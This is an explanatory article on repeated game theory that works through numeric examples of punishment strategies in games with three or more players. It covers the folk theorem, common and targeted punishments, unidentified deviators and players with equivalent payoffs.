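# Punishing deviations in games with many players: shared punishments and unidentified deviators

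## How does the threat of punishment hold an agreement together?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. One of its oldest questions is how an agreement can last when no court or government will enforce it. Firms in a cartel promise to keep prices high, but each could earn more by quietly undercutting the rest. Farmers who share a pasture could each put out more animals than they agreed to. The usual answer is that the parties deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who breaks the agreement can expect worse treatment later. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that many agreements hold only because a breach would destroy the chance of later agreements worth more than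 the gain from cheating.

The theory behind this answer is fairly simple with two players, but a third player complicates it in two ways. A punishment that hurts one player may benefit another, who then has less reason to keep the agreement. The players who ought to punish may also not know who broke the agreement.

### Games and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies. A pure strategy is one definite choice. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and the player chooses at random according to those probabilities. A strategy profile lists one strategy for every player. From here on, an agreement means the strategy profile that the players have undertaken to follow. A deviation occurs when one player, the deviator, departs from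 the agreement.

A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give the player a higher payoff against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, John Nash (1951) called such a combination of strategies an equilibrium point and proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one if players may use mixed strategies.

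In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy "if the strategies of the others are held fixed". Two players might still both gain by changing their strategies together, and Nash explicitly based the theory on the absence of coalitions. The game theorist Robert Aumann later proposed a stricter standard, strong equilibrium, under which no group can deviate in a way that makes all its members better off. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes Nash equilibrium as the special case in which the deviating group always has exactly one member. A system of punishments meant to support only a Nash equilibrium therefore has to deter lone deviators but not groups.

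### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard example of an agreement that needs enforcing is the prisoner's dilemma. Ann and Bob simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Ann defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Bob does, Ann gets 1 more by defecting, and the same is true of Bob. If they play once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

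Now suppose they play the same game round after round without a fixed end. The game they repeat is the stage game, and the whole sequence is the repeated game. A history is the record of play so far, or the part of it that a player sees. A strategy in the repeated game is a rule for choosing an action after every possible history, so it can include threats, such as cooperating for now but doing something else if the other player has defected.

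Players compare payoffs at different dates using a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 1 in every round from now on is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). Theorists usually multiply such sums by (1 − δ) to turn them into averages on the same scale as the stage game's payoffs. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, explains that δ can measure patience or the probability that the game continues for another round.

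The simplest threat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. Suppose that Bob follows it and Ann considers defecting. If she keeps cooperating, she gets 1 in every round, worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. If she defects, she gets 2 at once. Bob defects in every later round, and the best she can then do is to defect too, for 0. Cooperation is at least as good when

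1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 10 to Ann and defecting is worth 2, so she keeps the agreement. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth only about 1.67, so she defects. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, find the same threshold of 1/2 in their version of the game. Below it, no threat can sustain cooperation, and the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

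A known last round would also undo the agreement. Defecting in the last round can't be punished later, so both players defect in it. Cooperating in the round before it therefore earns no reward, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Adding players can make the threshold stricter even when everyone sees every action. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of n identical firms that share a market equally at the monopoly price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market's profit for one period, after which all the firms sell at cost and earn nothing. Since a loyal firm gets 1/n of the profit each period, the cartel holds when the discount factor δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The required discount factor is 1/2 for two firms and 0.9 for ten.

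### How hard can the others punish?

In the prisoner's dilemma the worst that Bob can do to Ann is to defect. In other games the worst punishment is less obvious, and its size sets a limit on what threats can achieve. The measure of it is the minmax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. For player i it is

vᵢ = min over a₋ᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ],

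where aᵢ is player i's action, a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone else, and uᵢ is player i's payoff.

The inner part of the formula gives the payoff player i gets from the best reply to each combination of actions the others might choose. The others then pick the combination that makes this payoff smallest. The order matters because the punished player gets to respond. For example, in a game where Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin, Ann wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. If Bob must choose a side first and Ann replies, she gets 1, so her minmax value in pure strategies is 1. If Ann chooses first and Bob replies, she gets −1, which is her max-min value. In any game, a player's max-min value is never larger than the minmax value.

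Bob can punish Ann more harshly by tossing his coin, since she then averages 0 whatever she shows. For this reason, punishments that use mixed strategies are often harsher. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that with three or more players, the others can sometimes push a player's payoff lower still by secretly coordinating their random choices. They set this possibility aside, as most of the literature does.

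No Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player less than the minmax value, because the player could always do at least that well by choosing a best reply in each round. Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least their minmax value, and strictly so if every player gets more.

### The folk theorem

The floor is almost the only restriction. A payoff profile is feasible if the players can reach it as a weighted average of payoffs in the stage game, for example by alternating between two outcomes. By the folk theorem for Nash equilibrium, every feasible payoff profile that gives each player strictly more than the minmax value is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that δ is close enough to 1. The name goes back to the 1950s, when several game theorists believed a result like this before anyone had published a proof. Aumann gave a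 general proof in 1959 for players who care only about long-run average payoffs.

The result covers unequal agreements as well as fair ones. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both minmax values are 0. Suppose that Ann cooperates in every round while Bob, by agreement, defects in four rounds out of ten. Ann averages 0.2 and Bob 1.4. If both are patient enough, the threat of permanent defection holds even this agreement together, because Ann's 0.2 is still better than 0. The theorem does not determine which of the many possible agreements the players will settle on, and some economists distrust repeated games for that reason. Ali finds this reaction strange because, if real dealings are repeated, leaving out the repetition yields a definite prediction but makes the model less true to the facts.

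The proof has three steps.

1. Agree on a path. The players fix a sequence of actions that produces the payoffs they want, and they follow it as long as nobody departs from it.
2. Detect a departure. After each round the players compare what happened with what the path required. If exactly one player's action differs, that player is the deviator. If two or more differ, everyone carries on as before. A complete strategy has to cover this case, but Nash equilibrium tests only lone deviations, so the rule for it is harmless.
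3. Hold the deviator to the minmax value forever. Each of the others plays a part in the combination of actions that does this.

To see that nobody gains by deviating, suppose that the path gives a player v in every round, that the player could grab at most M in a single round, and that the player's minmax value is m. In averages, deviating yields at most (1 − δ)M + δm. The agreement is safe if this does not exceed v, which is to say if

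δ ≥ (M − v)/(M − m).

Because v is greater than m, the fraction is less than 1, and a patient enough player will not deviate. The prisoner's dilemma has M = 2, v = 1 and m = 0, which gives 1/2 again. With many players, δ has to exceed the highest of their thresholds.

### Will the punishers punish?

In a Nash equilibrium, players can make threats that would hurt them to carry out, as long as they never have to. Ali illustrates this problem with a stage game called "Destroy the World".

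| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays up** | 5, 5 | 0, −10 |
| **Ann plays down** | 6, 2 | 0, −10 |

Ann and Bob agree that she will play up and he will play left, which gives them 5 each. Ann could get 6 by playing down. To deter her, Bob threatens to respond by playing right forever, which would leave her with 0 and make him lose 10 in every round. If Ann believes him, she never deviates, and Bob loses nothing by making the threat. But if she did deviate, Bob would be better off not carrying out the threat, and Ann can work this out in advance.

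Subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept introduced by the economist Reinhard Selten, rules out such threats. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every possible history onwards, including histories in which somebody has broken the agreement. A punisher must therefore do at least as well by punishing as by refusing, given what would follow a refusal. Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition without modification, because defection is a best response to defection.

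In other games the punishers need an incentive to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin show that it is always possible to provide one when there are two players. For a limited number of rounds after any deviation, each player takes the action that holds the other to the minmax value. Both then return to the agreement. If either player deviates during the punishment, it starts again.

In "Destroy the World", one round of punishment is enough. Ann plays down and Bob plays right for one round, and then they go back to 5 each. If Bob carries out the punishment, he gets −10 now and 5 in the next round. If he shirks and plays left, he gets 2 now, but the punishment moves to the next round, where he gets −10. His payoffs after that are the same either way, so he is willing to punish when −10 + 5δ ≥ 2 − 10δ, or δ ≥ 0.8. Ann needs much less patience to be deterred. Deviating gives her 6 and then 0, which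 is no better than 5 in both rounds once δ reaches 0.2. With this punishment, the agreement therefore requires δ ≥ 0.8, because Bob's threat isn't credible below that.

With three or more players, this construction can fail because there may be no combination of actions that holds everyone to the minmax value at once. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, notes that it is also impossible to give a punisher an incentive to punish if the punisher and the deviator have identical payoffs.

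### What the proof takes for granted

In the second step of the proof, the players compare the last round with the agreed path, and in the third they act against a particular person. Both steps rely on everyone learning after each stage what everyone chose, so that all the players know the same history. The handbook chapter *Repeated Games with Complete Information* includes this assumption in its basic model. Theorists call what players observe of past play "monitoring", and Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, distinguishes three kinds. Under perfect monitoring, all players see all actions. Under public monitoring, they all see the same signal, such as a market price, which may reveal the actions only in part. Under private monitoring, each player may see a different signal.

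Under perfect monitoring, everyone sees that a player has deviated and knows which player it was. With only two players, a player who complied can identify the deviator just from knowing that a deviation happened. Suppose Ann and Bob fish the same lake under agreed limits, and each sees only the total catch. If the total is too high and Bob kept to his limit, he knows Ann exceeded hers.

This inference fails when Carol joins as a third player. If Ann overfishes, Bob sees that the total is too high and knows that he is innocent, but he cannot tell whether Ann or Carol is responsible. Carol likewise cannot tell whether it was Ann or Bob. Both know that someone has broken the agreement, but neither can carry out the third step of the proof, which requires a punishment chosen to hurt one particular player. Unless some punishment would deter all three, the deviation may go unpunished or the wrong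 person may suffer for it.

News of a deviation may also fail to reach everyone. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players in a network who see only their neighbours' moves and can send messages only to those neighbours. In this setting, the folk theorem holds exactly when the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected if any one player is removed. News of a deviation can then reach every other player without passing through the deviator.

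## When does one punishment deter every player?

Ann, Bob and Carol can protect their fishing agreement without finding out who broke it if a single response, called a common punishment, would leave any of them worse off. They might agree that after any excessive total catch, all three will fish without limits for the rest of the season. This deters all three if unlimited fishing is bad enough for each of them.

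To define it exactly, let σ be the agreement and ρ another strategy profile. Then ρ is a common punishment for σ if, for every player i,

max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, ρ₋ᵢ) < uᵢ(σ).

The left side is the most player i can get when all the others play their parts of ρ. Player i's own part of ρ doesn't appear, because a deviator may refuse to play it. That part matters when another player has deviated and i has to help punish.

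In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) generalize the common punishment to a k-punishment strategy, which leaves any k players worse off than under the agreement when everyone else carries out the punishment. A common punishment is the case k = 1, and larger values of k cover coalitions. They ask when players can replace a trusted mediator by sending one another messages. Three players can always do so if they have a common punishment for the outcome they want, but in some games they can't without one. Four players don't need one if each acts alone and none is malicious.

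### One punishment each, or one for all?

A common punishment is a stronger requirement than individual rationality. The two conditions differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is":

- An agreement is strictly individually rational if for every player there is a way for the others to hold that player below the agreed payoff.
- An agreement has a common punishment if there is one profile that holds every player below the agreed payoff.

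A punishment that deters every player also deters each one individually. But even if each player can be deterred by some punishment, there may not be a single punishment that deters them all. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give a three-player game with an individually rational agreement for which no common punishment deters every player from deviating.

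### A three-player prisoner's dilemma

In some games a common punishment is easy to find. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol each cooperate or defect, and that a player's payoff is the number of cooperators, plus 2 if the player defects. Ann's payoffs are as follows.

| | Neither of the others cooperates | One cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

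Three players agree to cooperate, which gives them 3 each. Defecting always gains a player 1 and costs each of the others 1, so if all three defect, they get 2 each. No player can get more than 2 while the other two defect, so universal defection is a common punishment for breaking the agreement.

Under grim trigger, a player who keeps to the agreement gets 3 in every round. A deviator gets 4 once and 2 from then on. Nobody gains by deviating if

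3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ 1/2.

To carry out this threat, a player needs to know only how many players defected. If Ann cooperated and one player defected, the defector could be Bob or Carol, but her response is the same either way. She can work out the number of defectors from her own payoff. If she cooperated and got 2 instead of 3, she knows that one player defected.

The count must be reliable. In *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action*, Bendor and Mookherjee (1987) found that conditional cooperation can ease repeated prisoner's dilemmas with many players if every player perfectly monitors how individual choices affect the group's payoffs.

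Cooperation can be easier to sustain in a larger group. With the same payoff rule and n players, universal cooperation gives each player n, a lone defector gets n + 1, and universal defection still gives each player 2. The discount factor must be at least 1/(n − 1), which falls to 0.1 for eleven players because each player loses more if cooperation ends.

### Reverting to a bad equilibrium

Grim trigger works here because universal defection is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game and every player prefers the agreement to it. The general method goes back to *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971). A supergame is a game repeated without end. The players follow the agreement until somebody deviates, then play a particular stage-game equilibrium forever.

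Any Nash equilibrium that is worse than the agreement for every player is a common punishment. When the others play their equilibrium strategies, a player's best reply earns only the equilibrium payoff y, which is below the agreed payoff v. Players are patient enough if δ ≥ (M − v)/(M − y), which is the folk theorem's condition with y in place of the minmax value.

As with grim trigger, the punishers need no further incentive. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that Friedman explicitly considered only Nash equilibria of the repeated game, but that these strategies are also subgame perfect.

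A common punishment as defined above only has to hurt the deviator, so it need not have this property. Some writers therefore add it as a requirement. According to Abraham and colleagues, the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath required the punishment to be an equilibrium, and *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) uses a similar "punishment equilibrium".

### Mutual minmaxing

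The other standard method is harsher. In Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player strategy, the players hold each other to the minmax value for a while after either one deviates, so the punishment is again common to both.

With two players, every strictly individually rational agreement has a common punishment, meaning a single action profile that deters both players. Ann has only Bob to punish and Bob has only Ann, so each can choose the harshest action against the other without conflict. Requiring a punishment for each player is therefore equivalent to requiring one punishment that deters both.

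With three players, Bob's action has to help punish both Ann and Carol, and the best action against one may be useless against the other. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of this. Ann, Bob and Carol each choose heads or tails, and each gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different sides. But all three can't choose different sides, so at least two must match, and the third can get 1 by joining them.

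Randomising makes a common punishment harsher, but it can't hold all three players to their minmax value of 0. However they randomise, at least two of them choose the same side with a probability of at least 1/2 each, so the third can get at least 1/4 by choosing that side too. The harshest common punishment is for everyone to toss a fair coin, which gives each player 1/4.

Some games with many players have a profile that holds every player to their minmax value at once. Xiao, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Repeated Games With Intervention*, call this a mutual minmax profile and observe that it is common where people share a resource, because they all suffer when everyone takes as much as possible. In one of their examples, users send data through the same server. In a simple version with three users, each chooses a rate from 0 to 4, the server can handle a total of 12, and each user's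 payoff is their rate times the unused capacity.

| What the users do | Ann's payoff |
|---|---|
| All send 2, as agreed | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Ann sends 4 and the others send 2 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| All send 3, the one-shot Nash equilibrium | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| The others send 4 and Ann makes her best reply, 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| All send 4 | 4 × 0 = 0 |

Reverting permanently to the one-shot equilibrium deters a deviation if δ ≥ (16 − 12)/(16 − 9), or about 0.57. Alternatively, all three can send 4 for one round and then return to the agreement, restarting the punishment if anyone departs from it. A deviator gets 16 followed by 0, instead of 12 in both rounds, and does not gain if δ ≥ 1/3.

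The punishers now need an incentive to carry out the punishment, because a user who cut back to 2 during it would get 4 instead of 0. Cutting back would also delay the return to a payoff of 12 by a round, so the user gains nothing by it if 12δ ≥ 4, which again means δ ≥ 1/3. One round of mutual minmaxing therefore requires less patience than permanent reversion.

Making the punishment longer can be counterproductive. With two rounds, players wait longer for the reward for punishing, so the condition becomes 12δ² ≥ 4, or δ of at least about 0.58. Xiao and colleagues also found that, beyond a certain length, a longer punishment required more patient users. Their remedy is a device that sends traffic after a deviation. If it fills the server, everyone gets 0 whatever they do, so nobody gains by cutting back. The punishment can then last forever "regardless of which user deviated", and in the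 example δ only has to reach 1/4.

When the harshest punishment involves random choices, each punisher has to be indifferent between the actions they might randomly choose. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) explains that this requires later compensation that depends on the action each punisher took and is finely tuned to the discount factor. Players who see only a total might not have the information to provide this compensation.

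### What a common punishment costs

Innocent players suffer along with the guilty one, and sometimes suffer more. Suppose Ann defects once in the three-player prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, and grim trigger follows. Her total payoff is 22 instead of 30, while Bob and Carol get 20 each. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, uses this to explain why reciprocity works well in pairs but breaks down in larger groups, where players cannot retaliate against one defector without damaging the whole group's cooperation.

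The shared damage also makes the threat less believable. After Ann defects, all three would be better off going back to cooperating than carrying out the punishment. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that a threat may be implausible when punishing one player hurts the others, because the players may renegotiate instead. If Ann expects them to renegotiate, the threat doesn't deter her.

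*Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) gives a stricter result for groups that can jointly abandon a plan. If the plan requires all players to act alike after every history, as grim trigger does, it can support only actions that the players would have chosen without any threat. This is a serious problem when players can easily talk to one another after a breach. But their new agreement would also need a threat to enforce it, and players who have just waived one punishment have reason to expect they will waive the next.

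A false alarm is harmful for the same reason. If each of the three players defects by accident in 1% of rounds, grim trigger ends cooperation after about 34 rounds on average, compared with about 10 rounds for ten players. A cartel that can see only a fluctuating market price may start a price war when nobody has cheated.

Shorter punishments do less damage but also deter less. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, a deviator gains 1 at once and loses 1 in each round of punishment, so a punishment of L rounds deters deviation if δ + δ² + … + δᴸ ≥ 1.

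| Rounds of universal defection | Lowest δ that deters a deviation |
|---|---|
| 1 | No δ below 1 is enough |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| Forever | 0.50 |

A single round of punishment can be enough when players lose more from everyone defecting. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, modelled a population of 100 in which individuals played in groups and tended to copy more successful strategies. In each round, group members could pay into a common pool, which was multiplied and shared equally. The model included every strategy that responds only to the number of contributors in the previous round, or 128 strategies for a group of five. Players also made mistakes, in 5% of their choices in the main analysis.

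For groups of two to ten, the most successful pattern was "All-or-None", in which players contribute only after a round in which everybody or nobody contributed. If one player fails to contribute by mistake, everyone withholds in the next round. Because nobody contributed in that round, everyone contributes in the one after.

Such a brief punishment could work because players lost much more from it than they gained by deviating. In a group of five, a player who withheld a contribution gained 15% of its value, while each player lost more than three times the full contribution in a round when no one contributed. Where the gain and the loss are equal, as in the three-player prisoner's dilemma above, All-or-None would not deter a player who looks ahead.

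A common punishment often leaves a player with more than her minmax value, so it supports fewer agreements. Suppose the three users of the server agree that Ann will send 1 while Bob and Carol send 2.5 each. Ann gets 6 and the others get 15. Reverting to the one-shot equilibrium would raise Ann's payoff to 9, so the threat would not deter her from breaking the agreement. Two rounds of mutual minmaxing can still support it if δ is at least about 0.82. Fudenberg and Maskin similarly note that, for two firms choosing how much to produce, Friedman's theorem does not establish that they can sustain the Stackelberg outcome, in which one firm leads and the other adapts to it.

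In the game of heads and tails, mutual minmaxing isn't available either. The players could agree to match in one round out of ten, for an average of 0.1 each, which is above everyone's minmax value of 0. But even the harshest common punishment would give them 1/4. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that no subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives the players less than 1/4, however patient they are. Knowing who deviated wouldn't help, because all three always receive the same payoff, so the others can't punish one player without hurting themselves equally.

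## When must a punishment be aimed at one player?

A common punishment can also fail because the players' interests conflict. If whatever hurts Bob helps Carol, no single response will deter them both. The others then need a targeted punishment, one chosen to hurt the player who deviated.

### A game with no common punishment

In Cooper and colleagues' three-player example, Bob and Carol each cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives 3 to every player, including the cooperator, while defecting gives 8 to the defector and nothing to anyone else. Ann can do nothing, take 3 from Bob and give it to Carol, or take 3 from Carol and give it to Bob. Her choice never affects her own payoff. Each cell lists the payoffs of Ann, Bob and Carol in that order.

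| | Both cooperate | Only Bob defects | Only Carol defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann does nothing** | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 11, 3 | 3, 3, 11 | 0, 8, 8 |
| **Ann takes 3 from Bob** | 6, 3, 9 | 3, 8, 6 | 3, 0, 14 | 0, 5, 11 |
| **Ann takes 3 from Carol** | 6, 9, 3 | 3, 14, 0 | 3, 6, 8 | 0, 11, 5 |

The players agree that Bob and Carol will cooperate and Ann will do nothing, which gives them 6 each. Whatever the others do, Bob gains 5 by defecting, and so does Carol.

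To see that this agreement has no common punishment, take any strategy profile. Let b and c be the probabilities with which Bob and Carol cooperate in it, and let t be the average amount that Ann moves from Bob to Carol, which is negative if she mostly moves it the other way. Bob's best reply is to defect, and so is Carol's, so the most they can get is

- Bob: 8 + 3c − t
- Carol: 8 + 3b + t

Adding these cancels Ann's transfer and leaves 16 + 3(b + c), which is at least 16. So at least one of the two can get 8 or more, although the agreement gives them only 6.

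Stretching the punishment over many rounds doesn't help. Bob and Carol's combined payoff is at least 12 in every round, so a punishment that is the same whoever defected must leave at least one of them with an average of 6 or more. That player could defect, gain 5 and lose nothing afterwards.

### Aiming the punishment

Now suppose that everyone sees who defected. If it was Bob, Carol can defect and Ann can take 3 from him, so the most he can get is 8 − 3 = 5. This is his minmax value, and Carol's is also 5. Under a targeted version of grim trigger, Bob and Carol both defect forever after the first defection, and Ann takes 3 in every round from whoever defected first. Bob would get 11 once and 5 from then on, so he keeps the agreement if

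6/(1 − δ) ≥ 11 + 5δ/(1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ 5/6.

No other threat could support full cooperation at a lower δ, because the others can't hold Bob below 5.

The threat is also credible because the punishment is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. When Bob and Carol both defect, neither gains by cooperating, and Ann gets 0 whatever she does. Friedman's method uses a single equilibrium to punish everyone, but here the players need one that is bad for Bob and another that is bad for Carol. Bob and Carol both defect after the first defection, so Ann must know who defected first. If she takes from the wrong one, she rewards the deviator.

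Permanent punishment lowers Ann's payoff from 6 to 0. One round is enough if the deviator takes part in it. Suppose that after Bob defects, he has to cooperate for one round while Carol defects and Ann takes 3 from him. He gets 0, and then everyone returns to the agreement. If he defects again instead, he gets 5 but faces the same punishment in the next round. He accepts the punishment if 6δ ≥ 5, which again means δ ≥ 5/6. Under the same condition, he gains nothing by defecting in the first place, since getting 11 and then 0 is no better than getting 6 in both rounds.

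In both versions, the punishment depends only on who deviated. Fudenberg and Maskin credit Dilip Abreu with showing that players who discount the future lose nothing by using only such punishments. Besides the agreement itself, they need at most one course of play to punish each player.

### When the players have identical payoffs

Targeting is useless if the players' payoffs always rise and fall together, as they do in the game of heads and tails. Fudenberg and Maskin's proof that no subgame perfect equilibrium of that game pays less than 1/4 starts from the fact that, however the three players randomise in a round, at least one of them can get 1/4 or more by choosing the right side. Let α be the lowest average payoff in any subgame perfect equilibrium, and consider an equilibrium that pays α. (If none pays exactly α, the same argument works for equilibria that come arbitrarily close.)

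1. In the first round, some player can get at least 1/4 by deviating.
2. Whatever happens next must also be a subgame perfect equilibrium, so it pays that player at least α on average.
3. Deviating is therefore worth at least (1 − δ)/4 + δα.
4. In an equilibrium the deviation can't be profitable, so α ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δα. Subtracting δα from both sides and dividing by 1 − δ gives α ≥ 1/4.

The discount factor cancels out, so making the players more patient doesn't help. For example, if the lowest equilibrium payoff were 0.1 and δ were 0.9, some player could get at least 0.025 + 0.09 = 0.115 by deviating, which is more than 0.1.

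A Nash equilibrium can still give patient players an average of 0.1, but it relies on a threat that the punishers wouldn't carry out. After Ann deviates, Bob is supposed to choose heads and Carol tails forever. If Ann chooses heads, Carol could switch to heads and get 1. The others could promise Carol higher future payoffs for staying with tails, but Ann would benefit too, so she would no longer be punished. Sekiguchi (2022) calls this the "curse of equivalent payoffs" in *A Folk Theorem for Infinitely Repeated Games with Equivalent Payoffs*.

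### Rewarding the punishers

Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the folk theorem holds for subgame perfect equilibrium if the players can reward the punishers without rewarding the deviator. They start with a payoff profile slightly worse than the agreement for everyone but still above everyone's minmax value. After a deviation, the players hold the deviator to the minmax value for a fixed number of rounds. The players then move permanently to a variant of the slightly worse profile in which everyone except the deviator gets a small bonus, ε. A punisher who refuses to punish becomes the new deviator and loses the bonus forever. A punisher loses only a limited amount by punishing, whereas the bonus is worth about ε/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

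For this to work, the players must be able to give the bonus to everyone but the deviator, whoever that is. Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee this with a condition called full dimensionality, which requires the set of feasible payoff profiles to have as many dimensions as there are players. Such a set contains profiles where any one player's payoff can be raised or lowered slightly without changing anyone else's. In the game of heads and tails, every feasible profile gives all three players the same amount, so the set has only one dimension.

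The transfer game shows how the reward works if each transfer costs Ann 1. Permanent punishment is then no longer credible, because Ann would get −1 every round when she could get 0 by doing nothing. Suppose the players instead hold a deviator to the minmax value for ten rounds and then follow a pattern that depends on who deviated last. A public random draw decides which rounds make up the 10%.

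| Last player to deviate | Pattern after the punishment | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Full cooperation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ann | Bob and Carol defect in 10% of rounds | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Bob | Ann takes 3 from Bob in 10% of rounds | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Carol | Ann takes 3 from Carol in 10% of rounds | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

Each player does worst in the pattern that follows their own deviation. Xiao and colleagues call such a set of payoff profiles a player-specific punishment, which is the standard term.

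Suppose that Bob has defected and δ = 0.95. If Ann punishes him, she gets −1 per round for ten rounds and an average of 5.9 per round after that, for a discounted total of about 62.6. If she refuses, she gets 0 in that round and in the ten rounds of her own punishment, then an average of 5.4 per round, for a total of about 61.4. She therefore punishes Bob. If she got 5.4 afterwards in either case, punishing him would be worth only about 56.6, and she would refuse however patient she was.

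Threatening Ann with a longer punishment would also work here, but longer threats don't work in every game. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which punishing hurts the punisher more than the deviator, so each threat has to be longer than the one it enforces. Because players discount the future, adding distant rounds eventually makes almost no difference, and at some point no threat is long enough to enforce the one before it.

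Benso's strategies for networks combine a bonus of this kind with the compensation that makes punishers willing to randomise. Players must first pass on what their neighbours did, so that everyone knows what each punisher is owed.

### How different must the players' payoffs be?

Full dimensionality is more than the argument needs. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, replaced it with the condition that no two players have equivalent payoffs. Players i and j have equivalent payoffs if there are numbers c and d, with d greater than 0, such that

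uᵢ(a) = c + d·uⱼ(a) for every action profile a.

Such players rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, the same way, even if their payoffs are on different scales. Directly opposed players satisfy the condition, because d would have to be negative.

The original transfer game, in which transfers cost Ann nothing, meets this condition but not full dimensionality. Twice Ann's payoff plus three times Bob's and three times Carol's always equals 48, so the feasible profiles lie on a plane, and the players can't raise Bob's payoff without changing somebody else's. But when Ann takes 3 from Bob, his payoff falls, Carol's rises and Ann's stays the same, so no two of them have equivalent payoffs.

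Comparing players in pairs is enough because an equilibrium only has to deter one deviator at a time. Carol will be willing to punish Bob if punishing him leads to a better future for her than refusing does. This doesn't require adjusting all three players' payoffs independently. Abreu and colleagues show that if no two players have equivalent payoffs, and nobody is indifferent between all outcomes, every pair of players ranks some two outcomes differently. They then construct a weighted average of these outcomes for each player, giving the most weight to the ones that player likes least, so that each player gets less from their own average than from anyone else's. Mixing these averages with the agreement produces the futures that the punishments require.

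The condition is also necessary in games where no action profile can hold two players to their minmax values or below at once when both make best replies. In other games, players with equivalent payoffs may not cause a problem. If a single action profile holds all of them to their minmax values, the others can use it to punish the whole group.

Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, extended the theorem to games that fail the condition by changing the lower limit on payoffs. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, define Wen's effective minmax value for player i as

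vᵢ* = min over a of [ max over k in N(i) of ( max over aₖ of uₖ(aₖ, a₋ₖ) ) ],

where N(i) contains player i and everyone whose payoffs are equivalent to i's, with all their payoffs put on the same scale. For each action profile, the formula picks out the member of the group who could do best by changing their own action. The effective minmax value is the lowest that this best payoff can be. It therefore measures the harshest common punishment for the group. A player whose payoffs are not equivalent to anyone else's has the usual minmax value.

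In the game of heads and tails, the effective minmax value is 1/4 and the ordinary minmax value is 0. The proof of the 1/4 limit works for any such group if the effective minmax value replaces 1/4. Wen also proved the converse, that sufficiently patient players can support any feasible payoff profile that gives everyone more than their effective minmax value. Wen assumed that players observe one another's randomisation as well as the resulting actions. Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007), in *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, generalised the result to games in which players see only the actions.

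### Escaping the limit

Players with identical payoffs in every round may still disagree about when they want to receive them. Suppose that Ann's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.99. One sequence of payoffs gives each of them 1 in each of the next ten rounds and 0 afterwards. Another gives them 0 for ten rounds and 1 in every later round. Ann prefers the first sequence and Bob prefers the second, so the players can favour one of them over the other by changing the timing of payoffs. Guéron, Lamadon and Thomas (2011), in *On the folk theorem with one-dimensional payoffs and different discount factors*, studied a class of games in which all players receive the same payoff, either 0 or 1. If all their discount factors differ and are close enough to 1, a subgame perfect equilibrium can support any strictly individually rational payoff.

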